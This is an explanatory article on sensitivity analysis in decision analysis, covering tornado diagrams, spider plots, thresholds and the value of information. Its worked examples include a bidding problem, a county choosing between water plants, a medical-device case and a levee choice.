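# Sensitivity Analysis and the Claim That a Few Uncertain Inputs Drive Decisions

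## Decision models and what it means for an input to drive a choice

Decision analysis is a method for choosing between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. An analyst lists the possible actions, builds a model that computes how good each would be, and assigns probabilities to the unknown quantities. A model for a large investment can contain dozens of these quantities. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies them and records how the result changes. Practitioners often report that only a few of the quantities could change which action is best. In the business textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) describe diagrams that grow to 50 or 60 decisions and uncertainties, then shrink to between 5 and 10 after some general pruning and a sensitivity analysis.

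The method dates from the 1960s, when Ronald Howard of Stanford University named it and set out a procedure that begins by screening out inputs with little effect. The claim that a few uncertain inputs drive decisions has since become relevant to artificial intelligence. An AI system may produce a plan too complicated for the person responsible to follow. If only a few inputs affect whether it is the best plan, someone could present it to that person as a few tradeoffs. Whether this is safe depends on what it means for an input to "matter", and the word has more than one meaning.

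### What a decision model contains

McNamee and Celona define a decision as a commitment of resources that can be reversed only at some cost. Doing nothing is also a decision, because it gives up an opportunity. The *options* are the courses of action being compared (many textbooks call them "alternatives"). Except in the simplest problems, no list of options is complete, so the highest-ranked option is only the best of those someone thought to include.

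An *uncertain input* is a quantity in the model that nobody knows exactly, such as next year's demand or a competitor's price. The decision-maker controls the options but not the inputs, though the analyst sometimes has to decide which quantities count as which. For example, a manufacturer can set either its price or the number of units it sells, but not both, because the market determines the other.

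The *value measure* is the single number by which the model scores an option. In business it is usually net present value, the sum of all future cash flows after each has shrunk in proportion to how long the company must wait for it:

NPV = c₁/(1 + d) + c₂/(1 + d)² + … + cₘ/(1 + d)ᵐ

Here cᵢ is the cash that arrives i years from now and d is the discount rate. At a rate of 10 percent, $1 million arriving in ten years is worth about $386,000 today. Anything else the decision-maker cares about, such as goodwill or worker safety, needs a dollar value before it can be included in the sum.

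The model is any set of equations that turns an option and a full set of input values into that number. It can be crude. McNamee and Celona ask only that it be accurate enough to tell the options apart, reasoning that the uncertainty in the inputs will outweigh small errors in the equations.

To start the analysis, the team gives every input a central value, ideally a median, so that the true value is as likely to lie above it as below. Running the model with all inputs at their central values gives the *base case*. Each input also gets a *10–90 range*, with a 10 percent chance that the true value lies below the low end and a 10 percent chance that it lies above the high end. In the textbook's main worked example, a maker of medical equipment considers developing a diagnostic device, and the team puts the device's peak market share at 20 percent, with a range from 10 to 40.

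The base case can differ from the average result. For the new device, the base case is $27 million and the average over all the uncertainties is $25 million. The base case is higher partly because it assumes the engineers get the device to work, and the team gave that only a 90 percent chance.

That average is the *expected value*, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. A smaller example from the same book shows how an analyst uses it to choose. Positronics, a semifictional maker of scientific instruments, is bidding against one rival to supply an order, and the lower bid will win. Building the instruments will cost Positronics $200,000, $400,000 or $600,000, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. The rival will bid $400,000, $600,000 or $800,000, with probabilities of 35, 50 and 15 percent.

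| Positronics' bid | Chance of winning | Average profit if it wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 100% | –$100,000 | –$100,000 |
| $500,000 | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 |
| $700,000 | 15% | $300,000 | $45,000 |
| No bid | – | – | $0 |

Positronics should bid $500,000 if it goes by expected value. It may still lose the order, or win it and lose money on the work, but neither outcome would show that the decision was bad given what the company knew.

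Choosing by expected value makes sense when the stakes are modest relative to what the decision-maker owns. As they grow, most people will accept a smaller sum for certain in place of the gamble. Decision analysts call that sum the *certain equivalent*, and McNamee and Celona give an approximation for it:

certain equivalent ≈ expected value – variance / (2 × risk tolerance)

Variance measures how widely the results spread, and risk tolerance is a dollar figure that is larger for those who mind risk less. Suppose an option has an expected value of $50 million and a standard deviation of $30 million, which gives a variance of 900 when amounts are in millions. An organization with a risk tolerance of $300 million would value it at about 50 − 900/(2 × 300), or $48.5 million, which is a small correction. With a risk tolerance of $30 million, the organization would value the same option at only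 $35 million, and it could choose the wrong option if it ranked them by expected value.

### Three questions about one input

Suppose someone at Positronics asks whether the company's own cost or the rival's bid matters more. We can work out an answer from the book's probabilities, but the answer depends on which of three questions the person means.

One measure of an input's influence is its *swing*, the change in an option's value when that input moves from the low end of its range to the high end and everything else stays at base. If the lowest and highest figures above are the ends of each range, raising the cost from $200,000 to $600,000 turns a $300,000 profit on the $500,000 bid into a $100,000 loss, a swing of $400,000. The rival's bid has a swing of only $100,000, because Positronics either loses the order and makes nothing or wins it and makes $100,000. By this measure, cost matters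 four times as much. A tornado diagram, the standard chart of sensitivity analysis, ranks inputs by swing.

An input can matter because it changes which option is preferred. The *advantage* is the value of the preferred option minus the value of the best alternative. An input matters in this sense if some plausible value of it brings the advantage to zero, and that value is its *threshold*. With the rival's bid left uncertain, the $500,000 and $700,000 bids tie at a cost of $440,000, and the higher bid is better above that cost. The threshold is well inside the cost range, so cost can change the choice. The rival's bid can change it too, because Positronics should bid $700,000 if it knows that its rival will bid $800,000. An input can also have a very large swing but no threshold. McNamee and Celona observe that the largest uncertainties often raise or lower the value of every option by about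 the same amount, and they name macroeconomic conditions as the usual case.

The *information value* of an input is the average amount a decision-maker would gain by learning it before choosing. It depends on how often the knowledge would change the choice and how much the change would be worth. Suppose Positronics could learn its cost before bidding. In three cases out of four, it would still bid $500,000. In the fourth, where the cost is $600,000, it would bid $700,000 instead and turn an expected loss of $65,000 into an expected gain of $15,000. This $80,000 improvement has a probability of one quarter, so the average gain is $20,000. Knowing the rival's bid would help only if that bid were $800,000, which has a probability of 15 percent. Positronics could then raise its own bid and earn $200,000 more, for an average gain of $30,000.

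So the rival's bid has a quarter of the swing, but knowing it is worth 50% more. Even with only two inputs and four options, the ranking by swing differs from the ranking by information value. The claim that "three inputs drive this decision" is therefore incomplete until the analyst says which of these questions it answers. An input that accounts for most of the uncertainty in profit may not affect the choice, and anyone checking a recommendation needs to know which inputs do.

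### Howard's screening step

Howard's procedure addresses questions close to these three in turn. He described it in a 1968 paper, "The Foundations of Decision Analysis", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The procedure has three phases. The screening happens in the first, which uses no probabilities except those that define the ranges.

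In this deterministic phase, the analyst builds the model and gives each input a nominal value and a range that runs roughly from its 10 percent point to its 90 percent point. The analyst then varies one input at a time across its range, holding the others at their nominal values, and records the effect on the model's value. Inputs with a large effect go forward to the next phase, while the rest stay fixed at their nominal values from then on.

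In the probabilistic phase, the analyst assigns probability distributions to the surviving inputs and finds the best option given all the uncertainty together. The analyst then runs a second kind of sensitivity test, fixing one input at each of its possible values in turn, leaving the others uncertain, and recording the certain equivalent of the decision. Howard allowed the analyst either to pick the best option again for each value of the input or to keep the original choice throughout. Where these two versions of the test give different results, knowing the input would have changed the choice.

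The informational phase determines how much it is worth paying to learn the true value of an input. Howard framed this as the highest fee a decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal it.

His main reason for screening was to save computing. He estimated that a run of the probabilistic sensitivity test might need ten times as much computing as a run of the deterministic one, and a run in the informational phase ten times as much again. He thought it very unrealistic to carry every possibly relevant input through all three phases. Computing is far cheaper now, but the order of work has survived. McNamee and Celona still use one-at-a-time swings to decide which inputs to give a probability distribution, and set the others to their base values.

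Howard also saw that an input could look vital in the deterministic phase but prove relatively unimportant once the other inputs were treated as uncertain too. That error is harmless because a later phase corrects it. Dropping an input that matters is harder to catch, because the input does not appear in the later phases unless the analyst goes back for it. Howard warned that in some problems the analyst would have to vary several inputs together instead of one at a time. Because the number of combinations grows so fast, he left it to the analyst to judge which ones to try.

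None of this is evidence that few inputs matter. An analyst who can study only six inputs will end up with a list of six, however much the other fifty might affect the decision. The stronger claim, that the short list contains nearly everything important, is about how decision problems tend to be structured. McNamee and Celona make this claim when they write that a few uncertainties "ordinarily" dominate a problem, and it needs separate evidence.

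### A county chooses a water plant

We can test the claim with a small invented example in which a county must build one of two water plants, A or B. The county compares the plants by net present value. With every input at its central value, A is worth $50 million and B is worth $40 million.

Four inputs are uncertain. Each is equally likely to be high or low, and they are independent, so learning one gives no clue about the others. The table shows how much each input adds to or subtracts from each plant's value.

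| Uncertain input | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for water | +30 if high, –30 if low | +30 if high, –30 if low |
| A's construction cost | –16 if high, +16 if low | none |
| A's upkeep | –4 if high, +4 if low | none |
| B's resale value | none | +8 if high, –8 if low |

The effects add. If demand is high, A's construction cost and upkeep are low, and B's resale value is low, then A is worth 50 + 30 + 16 + 4 = 100 and B is worth 40 + 30 – 8 = 62. There are sixteen combinations, all equally likely.

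The example gives each input two possible values instead of a full range, and it assumes that each input has the same effect whatever the others do, which may not hold in real models. A real county would also have trouble agreeing on the value measure. McNamee and Celona exclude public decisions from their book partly because different groups in a society hold conflicting values. The example assumes that the county has settled this and will choose by expected value. Because the ups and downs of each input cancel on average, each plant's expected value equals its base value. The county therefore prefers A, which is worth 10 more than B on average.

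## How a tornado diagram ranks uncertain inputs

An analyst advising the county would probably start with a tornado diagram for plant A. The chart has one horizontal bar for each uncertain input, and the length of the bar is the input's swing. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, so the chart narrows like a funnel cloud.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every input a base value and a 10–90 range, whose ends are its low and high values.
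2. Run the model once with every input at its base value.
3. Choose one input and run the model at its low value, then at its high value, leaving everything else at base.
4. Record the swing, return that input to base, and do the same for the next one.
5. Sort the inputs by swing.

Every input's range should cover the same probability. SmartOrg's *Sensitivity Example*, a tutorial for the company's tornado software, explains that 10–90 ranges make the bars comparable because each range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. If one expert gives a range that covers almost every possible value and another gives a narrow range around the base value, the longer bar may reflect only the first expert's caution.

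A chart of n inputs takes 2n + 1 runs, with a low and a high run for each input and one base run shared by all of them. SmartOrg's tutorial has 13 inputs, so the software runs the model 27 times. Running every combination of low, base and high values would take 3¹³ runs, or 1,594,323. The simulation package GoldSim repeats the base run for each input, according to its help page *Sensitivity Analysis*, so ten inputs take 30 runs instead of 21.

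The swing is usually the result at an input's high value minus the result at its low value, but this can understate the input's effect when the best or worst result comes from the middle of the range. Suppose a farm makes $50,000 in a normal year and $20,000 if the weather is either very dry or very wet. The swing would be zero, even though rainfall matters. SmartOrg's software therefore uses the difference from the base case when that is larger, so it would record a swing of $30,000.

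### The chart for plant A

Plant A is worth $50 million in the base case. With four inputs, the analyst needs nine runs. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Uncertain input | A's value at the input's low | A's value at the input's high | Swing | Swing squared | Share of squared swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for water | 20 | 80 | 60 | 3,600 | 77% |
| A's construction cost | 66 | 34 | 32 | 1,024 | 22% |
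| A's upkeep | 54 | 46 | 8 | 64 | 1% |
| B's resale value | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The tornado diagram looks like this:

```
Demand              ==============================
Construction cost          ================
Upkeep                           ====
B's resale value                   |
                    20            50             80
```

The two cost bars run in the opposite direction from demand. A is worth more when a cost is low, so the low value goes at the right-hand end. Analysts usually write the input's values at the two ends of each bar to make the direction clear.

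Each tornado diagram of this kind covers one option. The chart for plant A has no bar for B's resale value because that value can't affect what A is worth. A chart for plant B would show B's resale value with a swing of 16 and leave out A's construction cost and upkeep.

### From swings to shares

The last two columns of the table use McNamee and Celona's calculation for turning bar lengths into shares of the total uncertainty. In their approximation, uncertainty lowers the certain equivalent through the variance of the results, so they measure an input's importance by the variance it contributes.

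Suppose the model's value V is close to a straight line in each input over that input's range:

V ≈ V₀ + b₁(x₁ – m₁) + b₂(x₂ – m₂) + … + bₙ(xₙ – mₙ)

Here V₀ is the base-case value, mᵢ is the base value of input i, and bᵢ is how much V changes when xᵢ rises by one unit. If the inputs are independent, the variances of the separate terms add up:

variance of V ≈ b₁²σ₁² + b₂²σ₂² + … + bₙ²σₙ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of input i. The swing sᵢ is the size of bᵢ multiplied by the width of the input's range. For a normal distribution, the 10–90 range is about 2.56 standard deviations wide, so sᵢ is 2.56 times bᵢσᵢ, ignoring the sign. The 2.56 is the same for every input and cancels when we divide:

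share of input i = sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

For plant A, the squares add up to 4,688, so demand's share is 3,600/4,688, or 77 percent. The formula is exact here because the effects add and the inputs are independent. The ranges are two equally likely values instead of 10–90 ranges, but that changes the 2.56 to 2 for every input, so the shares stay the same. Treating upkeep as known has little effect on the uncertainty in A's value, lowering the standard deviation from $34.2 million to $34.0 million.

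Squaring makes the long bars count for more. Demand makes up 60 percent of the total bar length but 77 percent of the total squared swing, while upkeep drops from 8 percent to 1 percent. Squaring is correct for variance, but it can make the remaining uncertainty look smaller than it is. If the top inputs account for 90 percent of the variance, the other inputs still have a combined standard deviation of about 32 percent of the total, because the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32.

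Readers are likely to see such percentages in commercial software too. Oracle says the results table in its tornado tool has a column for the cumulative percentage of explained variation.

The derivation requires independent inputs, variations small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, and ranges that are all the same multiple of their inputs' standard deviations. Real models usually fall short of at least one of these conditions.

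### The Diagnostics case

McNamee and Celona's medical-device example has all of these difficulties in it. Diagnostics, a division of a company called Medequip, sells two devices, DiagStatic and DiagRF. It has the resources to develop at most one new product, and its head has to submit a budget request. The project team settled on three options:

- Milk Existing Products: keep selling both devices for as long as feasible, then discontinue them.
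- DiagRF Plus: upgrade DiagRF using current technology and leave DiagStatic as it is.
- DiagStatic New: develop a completely new design to replace DiagStatic, and keep selling DiagRF for as long as feasible.

The team drew a diagram of everything that might affect net present value and removed some items as too small to model, such as extra sales of other Medequip equipment. It then built a spreadsheet and gave ranges to 19 inputs. A chart for one option took 39 runs.

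The team started with DiagStatic New. The new device's peak market share accounted for 64.5 percent of the squared swing. Whether the engineers could get the device to work brought the total to 87 percent, and the device's starting price and yearly price growth brought it to 96 percent. The nine inputs at the bottom of the chart together contributed less than 0.1 percent.

So two of the 19 inputs cover 87 percent. But five of the 19 describe DiagRF Plus, which the company wouldn't be selling under this option, and they have no bar for the same reason B's resale value had none. Two out of 14 is a fairer count. That is still a small share, but any spreadsheet that covers several options will contain inputs like these, and counting them makes the concentration look greater than it is.

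The bar lengths also differ less than the percentages do. The percentages imply that the bar for market share is only about 1.7 times as long as the bar for technical success, and a little under four times as long as the one after that.

#### An input that either succeeds or fails

McNamee and Celona warn that technical success has no 10–90 range and distorts the percentages. The device either works or it doesn't, so the analyst runs the model once for each case. O'Reilly's *How to Develop a Tornado Graph*, an extract from the handbook *Decision Analysis for Managers*, gives the same instruction and has the analyst rank the difference between the two results alongside the ordinary swings.

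The length of the bar for technical success doesn't depend on how likely failure is. With a 90 percent chance of success, this input has two possible values a distance s apart, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × s², or 0.09s². For the ordinary inputs, the team later assigned probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent to the low, base and high values. If the low and high values are also s apart and the base is midway between them, the variance is 0.125s². The formula treats both kinds of input alike, so it overstates the variance from technical success by about 40 percent relative to the others.

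After a correction, the share of the variance attributed to technical success falls from 23 percent to about 17 percent, while the share attributed to market share rises to about 69 percent. The two inputs still account for about 86 percent together, so the distortion is harmless here. It would have been serious if the chance of failure had been 1 percent, because the bar for technical success would have been just as long and the formula would have overstated that input's contribution to the variance more than twelvefold.

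#### Inputs that move together

The team also realized that several of its inputs weren't independent. The model had a separate price growth rate for each of the four products, but all four rates depended on the same pressure to reduce medical spending. If one price grew slowly, the others probably would too. Similarly, the growth rates of the products' unit costs all depended on the underlying economics of the business.

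McNamee and Celona's remedy is a *joint sensitivity*. The analyst sets all the inputs in a group to their low values together, then to their high values, and draws one bar for the group. The team replaced eight growth rates with two joint inputs, which reduced the chart from 19 bars to 13.

Grouping inputs matters because the analyst adds swings in the same direction before squaring them. Two inputs with swings of s₁ and s₂ contribute s₁² + s₂² to the total if they are independent, and (s₁ + s₂)² if they always move together. Four inputs with swings of $5 million each would contribute 4 × 25 = 100 if independent and 20² = 400 if they move together. Several short bars can therefore contribute as much as one long bar when their inputs move together.

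For DiagStatic New, varying the price growth rates together instead of separately raised their share of the squared swing only modestly, from a little under 5 percent to 7 percent. Varying them together assumes that prices move in lockstep, which is the extreme case, so the joint bar is too long if prices are only loosely linked.

The book requires that a joint input be independent of everything else on the chart, and the team probably did not achieve this. In the team's first diagram, competition affected both the selling price and the market share, so a strong rival would lower both. Yet in the final charts the team treated the new device's starting price and peak market share as independent. Their combined contribution is probably larger than the charts show.

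#### Three options, three charts

After defining the joint inputs, the team drew a chart for each option. The table lists the four inputs with the largest swings in each chart, along with their shares of the total squared swing.

| Option | Base case | Four largest inputs | Total of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Existing Products | $13 million | Yearly change in DiagRF's market share (62.0%), price growth (21.6%), RF devices' fraction of the market in 2010 (13.0%), size of the total market in 2010 (1.7%) | 98.3% |
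| DiagRF Plus | $24 million | Its peak market share (28.0%), its starting price (25.3%), RF devices' fraction of the market in 2010 (24.5%), price growth (17.2%) | 95.0% |
| DiagStatic New | $27 million | Its peak market share (62.7%), technical success (22.0%), price growth (7.2%), its starting price (4.2%) | 96.1% |

Each option has a different input at the top of its chart, so no single input matters most to the value of every option. One input accounts for more than 60 percent of the squared swing for DiagStatic New and for Milk Existing Products. But for DiagRF Plus, the top two inputs account for only 53 percent, and it takes all four to exceed 80 percent.

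After presenting these charts, McNamee and Celona give a general rule that in most problems with more inputs and complex models, the top three or four inputs capture 80 to 90 percent of the effects of uncertainty. In the Diagnostics charts, the effects are even more concentrated. The rule comes from their consulting experience, and they don't give the number of cases behind it. SmartOrg also claims in its tutorial that a few critical inputs account for most of the uncertainty in most analyses, but SmartOrg published the book, so this is hardly independent support. The percentages also refer to an option's value, not to the choice between options.

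### What happens to the inputs near the bottom

The analyst next fixes the inputs with short bars at their base values, as in Howard's procedure. In SmartOrg's tutorial, a company is considering a new product with a base-case value of $152 million. Price and peak market share have the longest bars, followed by noticeably shorter bars for unit cost and the number of years before sales decline. SmartOrg concludes that the company can ignore the other nine inputs for practical purposes. With three values each, the remaining four inputs have only 81 combinations.

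The Diagnostics team combined three charts and kept seven inputs: the peak market shares of the two possible new devices, their starting prices, the joint price growth rate, RF devices' fraction of the market, and technical success. McNamee and Celona state that these seven account for almost all of the uncertainty in the three options.

That isn't true of Milk Existing Products. The longest bar in its chart, the yearly change in DiagRF's market share, accounts for 62 percent of the squared swing, but the team left it out. Only two of the seven inputs the team kept have a noticeable effect on this option, and together they account for about 35 percent.

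The omission probably did no harm. In the charts, the same input accounts for 62 percent of the total squared swing for Milk Existing Products but only about 1 percent for DiagStatic New. The old DiagRF would sell on the same terms under both options, so its swing in dollars should be about the same. The value of DiagStatic New must therefore be roughly seven times as uncertain as the value of Milk Existing Products. By omitting the input, the team left out most of the uncertainty in Milk Existing Products, but that option had little uncertainty to begin with and trailed the other two by at least $9 million on average.

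A share of squared swing is therefore a poor guide for comparing charts of different options. Someone who looked only at the percentages would think the team had made a serious mistake, but would not think so after looking at the dollar amounts.

### What a spider plot adds

Each bar in a tornado diagram shows the model's results at the two ends of an input's range, but not the results in between. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, count this as a limitation because the chart cannot reveal a curved relationship between an input and the result.

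A *spider plot* shows the percentage change in an input from its base value on the horizontal axis and the value of the option on the vertical axis. Each input has its own line, and all the lines cross at the base case. The analyst runs the model at several points along each line, so any bend is visible.

In SmartOrg's tutorial, the new product is worth $21 million at a peak market share of 10 percent, $152 million at the base share of 35 percent, and $230 million at 50 percent. On a spider plot, the line for this input would start 71 percent below the base share and end 43 percent above it. The product's value rises by about $5.2 million per percentage point of share on both sides of the base, so the line is nearly straight. Extending it downward puts the break-even share at about 6 percent. A reader could calculate this from the labels on a tornado bar, but on a spider plot it is where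 the extended line crosses zero.

A tornado bar can be long because the option's value responds strongly to the input or because the input is very uncertain. A spider plot shows these two things separately. The steepness of a line gives the response to a given percentage change in the input, and the line's horizontal extent gives the input's range. An analyst considering a redesign to make a product less exposed to an input will care about the steepness, while someone planning market research will care about the range.

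Kozlova and Yeomans object that a spider plot moves all inputs by the same percentages, which is rarely realistic. A price might vary by 10 percent while a market share could double. The objection is weaker if the analyst stops each line at the limits of its input's range, and *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* lists those limits among the things a spider plot shows. The percentage scale also doesn't suit two inputs in the Diagnostics model: technical success, and growth in the new device's price, which has a base value of zero and so stays at zero under any percentage change.

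Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 journal articles on real options, a method for valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. All mentioned sensitivity analysis in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Two thirds used one-at-a-time analysis; spider plots appeared in 20 percent and tornado diagrams in 16 percent. Most of these studies could have used either chart, because two thirds tested between two and five inputs and only 6 percent tested more than ten. A spider plot of the Diagnostics model's 19 inputs would be hard to read because all the lines would cross at one point. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends often using both charts, since a tornado diagram can summarize many inputs and a spider plot gives more detail about a few. Both charts vary one input at a time, so neither can show what happens when two inputs change together.

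## Inputs that move the value and inputs that change the choice

Demand has the longest bar in plant A's tornado diagram, but the county can ignore it when choosing a plant. It changes the value of both plants by the same amount, so A's advantage (A's value minus B's) stays the same. To show this on a chart, the analyst draws a tornado diagram for the advantage, following the same procedure as before but calculating the difference between the two plants' values in each run. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

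| Uncertain input | Advantage at the input's low | Advantage at the input's high | Swing | Share of squared swing | Share in A's own chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's construction cost | 26 | –6 | 32 | 76% | 22% |
| B's resale value | 18 | 2 | 16 | 19% | 0% |
| A's upkeep | 14 | 6 | 8 | 5% | 1% |
| Demand for water | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 77% |

In the chart below, the colons mark zero, where the two plants are worth the same:

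```
Construction cost   ======:=========================
B's resale value          : ================
Upkeep                    :     ========
Demand                    :         |
                   -6     0         10             26
```

Only construction cost crosses zero by itself, though upkeep and resale value could do so together, since 10 – 4 – 8 = –2. B's resale value had no bar in A's chart and now has the second longest.

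TreeAge, a commercial program used in health economics, can draw this chart. Its help page, *8.6 Tornado*, describes a version centered on the difference in net benefit between two treatments.

### Why shared uncertainties cancel

Chávez and Henrion (1994), in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*, pointed out that an input can be highly correlated with a model's result and still have no effect on which option is best. They gave the reason in a short piece of algebra. Suppose the value of each option is close to a straight line in each input, and let bᵢ be the slope for the best option and cᵢ the slope for the second best. The advantage is then also a straight line in each input, with slope bᵢ – cᵢ. If the inputs are independent, input i contributes this much to the variance of the advantage:

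(bᵢ – cᵢ)² σᵢ²

The formula for the variance of a single option's value has bᵢ² in place of (bᵢ – cᵢ)². An input with the same slope for both options cancels out of the advantage, however uncertain it is. If an input affects only one option, it adds as much variance to the advantage as it does to that option's value.

Chávez and Henrion applied the method to a military model for evacuating American civilians from a country in crisis. The model had more than 100 inputs, nine of them uncertain, and compared 27 plans. Their version of the method covers only the top two options, so it could miss an input whose main effect is to lift the third-ranked plan into first place.

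Shared uncertainties are probably common because options usually compete to do the same job. Two plants that serve the same county face the same demand, interest rates and general economic conditions. This fits McNamee and Celona's remark that the largest uncertainties often move every option together.

The effects cancel only partly when one option is more exposed than the other. If B were a smaller plant that gained or lost only $15 million with demand, the advantage would range from –$5 million to $25 million, and demand could change the choice. Similarly, an economic downturn will hurt an expensive expansion more than a cheap repair.

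Cancellation also depends on which options are being compared. Suppose the county could buy water from a neighbor under a contract worth $30 million regardless of demand. Plant A would still be best on average, at $50 million, but if demand were low it would be worth $20 million, less than the contract. Adding the contract would turn demand from an irrelevant input into one that changes the choice half the time.

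An analyst can also lose the cancellation by simulating each option separately. With one random demand figure for A and another for B, the standard deviation of the advantage would be $46 million instead of $18 million, and the choice would look much less certain than it is. *Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts* lists earlier studies that compared the environmental effects of products, some of which sampled the products dependently and others independently.

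### Thresholds and the probability of a change

Construction cost reaches its threshold when it lowers A's value by $10 million. If the effect is linear, that point is five eighths of the way from the central cost to the high cost. The other three inputs have no threshold within their ranges.

To find how likely an input is to cross its threshold, the analyst needs the *probability of decision change*, the chance that learning the input's true value would lead the decision-maker to pick a different option. *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty* (Goda and Yamada, 2021) defines both the threshold and this probability by averaging over the other uncertain inputs instead of fixing them at their base values. In the county's example, averaging over the other inputs and fixing them give the same result because the inputs' effects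 add.

Construction cost is equally likely to be high or low. If the county learns that the cost is high, it switches from A to B, because A is then worth $34 million on average, against B's $40 million. If the cost is low, the county stays with A. Learning the construction cost therefore changes the choice half the time.

This probability depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the length of the bar. If construction cost were normally distributed, with the same two values as its 10th and 90th percentiles, the bar and the threshold would be unchanged, but the cost would exceed the threshold only about 21 percent of the time.

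Now suppose the county could learn all four inputs before choosing. Demand makes no difference, so there are eight equally likely cases to check:

| A's construction cost | A's upkeep | B's resale value | Advantage | Better plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | –18 | B |
| High | High | Low | –2 | B |
| High | Low | High | –10 | B |
| High | Low | Low | 6 | A |
| Low | Any | Any | 14 to 38 (four cases) | A |

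With complete knowledge, the county would change its choice in three cases out of eight, which is less often than if it learned only the construction cost. If it knew only that cost, it would switch to B whenever the cost was high, and one in four of those switches would be a mistake. Complete knowledge prevents those mistakes. So a higher probability of decision change doesn't always mean more useful information.

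### An engineering choice among three systems

In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) work through a choice among three protection systems, such as three heights of levee. A stronger system costs more but leaves smaller expected losses. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| System | Expected loss | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
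| 1 | 5.31 | 13 | 18.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 15 | 15.84 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 17 | 17.12 |

System 2 has the lowest total. Research could in principle determine five of the model's inputs: the true capacity of each system, the typical size of the largest load, and the cost of failure, which is the damage for each unit by which the load exceeds capacity. The largest load that will actually occur is also uncertain, but Straub and colleagues leave it out of the ranking because nobody can learn it in advance.

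| Uncertain input | Affects system 2's loss? | Probability of decision change | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of system 1 | No | 36% | €459,000 |
| Typical load | Yes | 37% | €336,000 |
| Capacity of system 2 | Yes | 7% | €81,000 |
| Cost of failure | Yes | 1% | €2,000 |
| Capacity of system 3 | No | 0% | €0 |

System 1's capacity is the input most worth learning, even though it has no effect on system 2, the preferred system. A tornado diagram for system 2 would have no bar for it. But if system 1 turned out to be strong enough, the engineer could buy it instead and save €2 million on the purchase.

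System 3's capacity can't change the choice because system 3 would cost €17 million even if it never failed, which is more than system 2's total cost (see the table of costs).

The expected losses of all three systems rise and fall in proportion to the cost of failure. At the mean failure cost, system 2 has expected losses €4.47 million lower than system 1, but its price is €2 million higher. System 1 would become the best choice only if the failure cost fell to about 45 percent of its mean, where the difference in expected losses would shrink to the difference in price. The chance of a failure cost that low is about 1 percent.

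The typical load has a central value of 7.5 and two thresholds. The engineer should choose system 1 below about 7, system 2 between about 7 and 9, and system 3 above about 9. An analyst who compared system 2 with only one of the other systems would find only one threshold.

The two kinds of ranking sometimes agree. In a second version of the example, the engineer can choose any capacity instead of one of three systems. For this version, Straub and colleagues also calculate *first-order Sobol' indices*, which measure the share of the variance in a model's output that would disappear, on average, if one input became known. The index is 30 percent for the system's strength, 26 percent for typical load and 2 percent for the cost of failure. Ranking the inputs by information value gives the same order, probably because the engineer is adjusting a single design, so no input applies only to a competing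 one.

Straub and colleagues prefer information value partly because it is measured in euros. A Sobol' index can show that one input is more important than another, but not whether either is worth investigating. They also complain that analysts often choose a sensitivity measure out of habit. They show that the Sobol' index measures importance to a decision in one special case, where the decision-maker picks a number to match the model's output and the penalty grows with the square of the error. That case fits setting a capacity to meet an unknown demand better than choosing among three systems.

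### When one option is best across every range

If the advantage stays positive for every plausible combination of inputs, every probability of decision change is zero. Straub and colleagues found this in a model that compared three possible sites for a Swiss nuclear waste repository by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large Sobol' index at all three sites, because faster uplift makes exposure more likely everywhere. But Nördlich Lägern had the lowest probability of exposure at every rate of uplift, so the uplift rate had no information value, and neither did any of the model's other inputs.

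According to the paper, more data on these inputs would not change the decision. That applies only to ranking the three sites on erosion, which was one of 13 criteria in the real selection. Judging whether the best site is safe enough would still require knowing about uplift, because the site is then compared with a fixed standard that doesn't change with uplift.

How much an input matters to a choice also depends on how close the options are. In another of the paper's cases, Straub and colleagues consider whether to build a flood basin on the Danube, using results from an unfinished model. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the basin is worth €6.8 million more than it costs. Learning the size of indirect flood damage would be worth up to €215,000, while learning either of two other inputs would be worth almost nothing. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the basin's net value rises to €27.7 million,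 and learning any of the inputs would be worth practically nothing. The Sobol' indices don't change, so indirect damage still accounts for as much of the variance as before, but it can no longer plausibly make the basin a bad investment.

The rankings disagree completely in only one of these two real cases, the Swiss one. In the flood model, indirect damage ranks first by both measures, though the Sobol' indices show a smaller gap between the inputs. The paper shows that the rankings can differ, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

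### Changes of choice that cost almost nothing

The probability of decision change also has a weakness, because it doesn't account for how much a wrong choice would cost. Suppose the county must also choose between two suppliers of pumps. The first is cheaper by $1,000 on average, but an uncertain freight charge will raise or lower that difference by $20,000, with equal probability. Learning the freight charge would change the choice half the time, as often as learning the construction cost of plant A, so both inputs get the same score. But choosing the wrong pumps would cost the county $19,000, while ignoring a high construction cost would leave it $6 million worse off on average.

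A low probability of decision change can also mislead. Goda and Yamada describe two inputs with nearly equal information value, one of which changes the choice with a probability of 0.1587 and the other with a probability of 0.0013. The rarer change must therefore be worth more than a hundred times as much when it happens. Straub and colleagues recommend the probability of decision change because it is easy to explain, and suggest that decision-makers will more readily accept an uncertainty when that probability is small. In a case like Goda and Yamada's, accepting the uncertainty in the second input could be a mistake, because resolving it is worth nearly as much as resolving the first.

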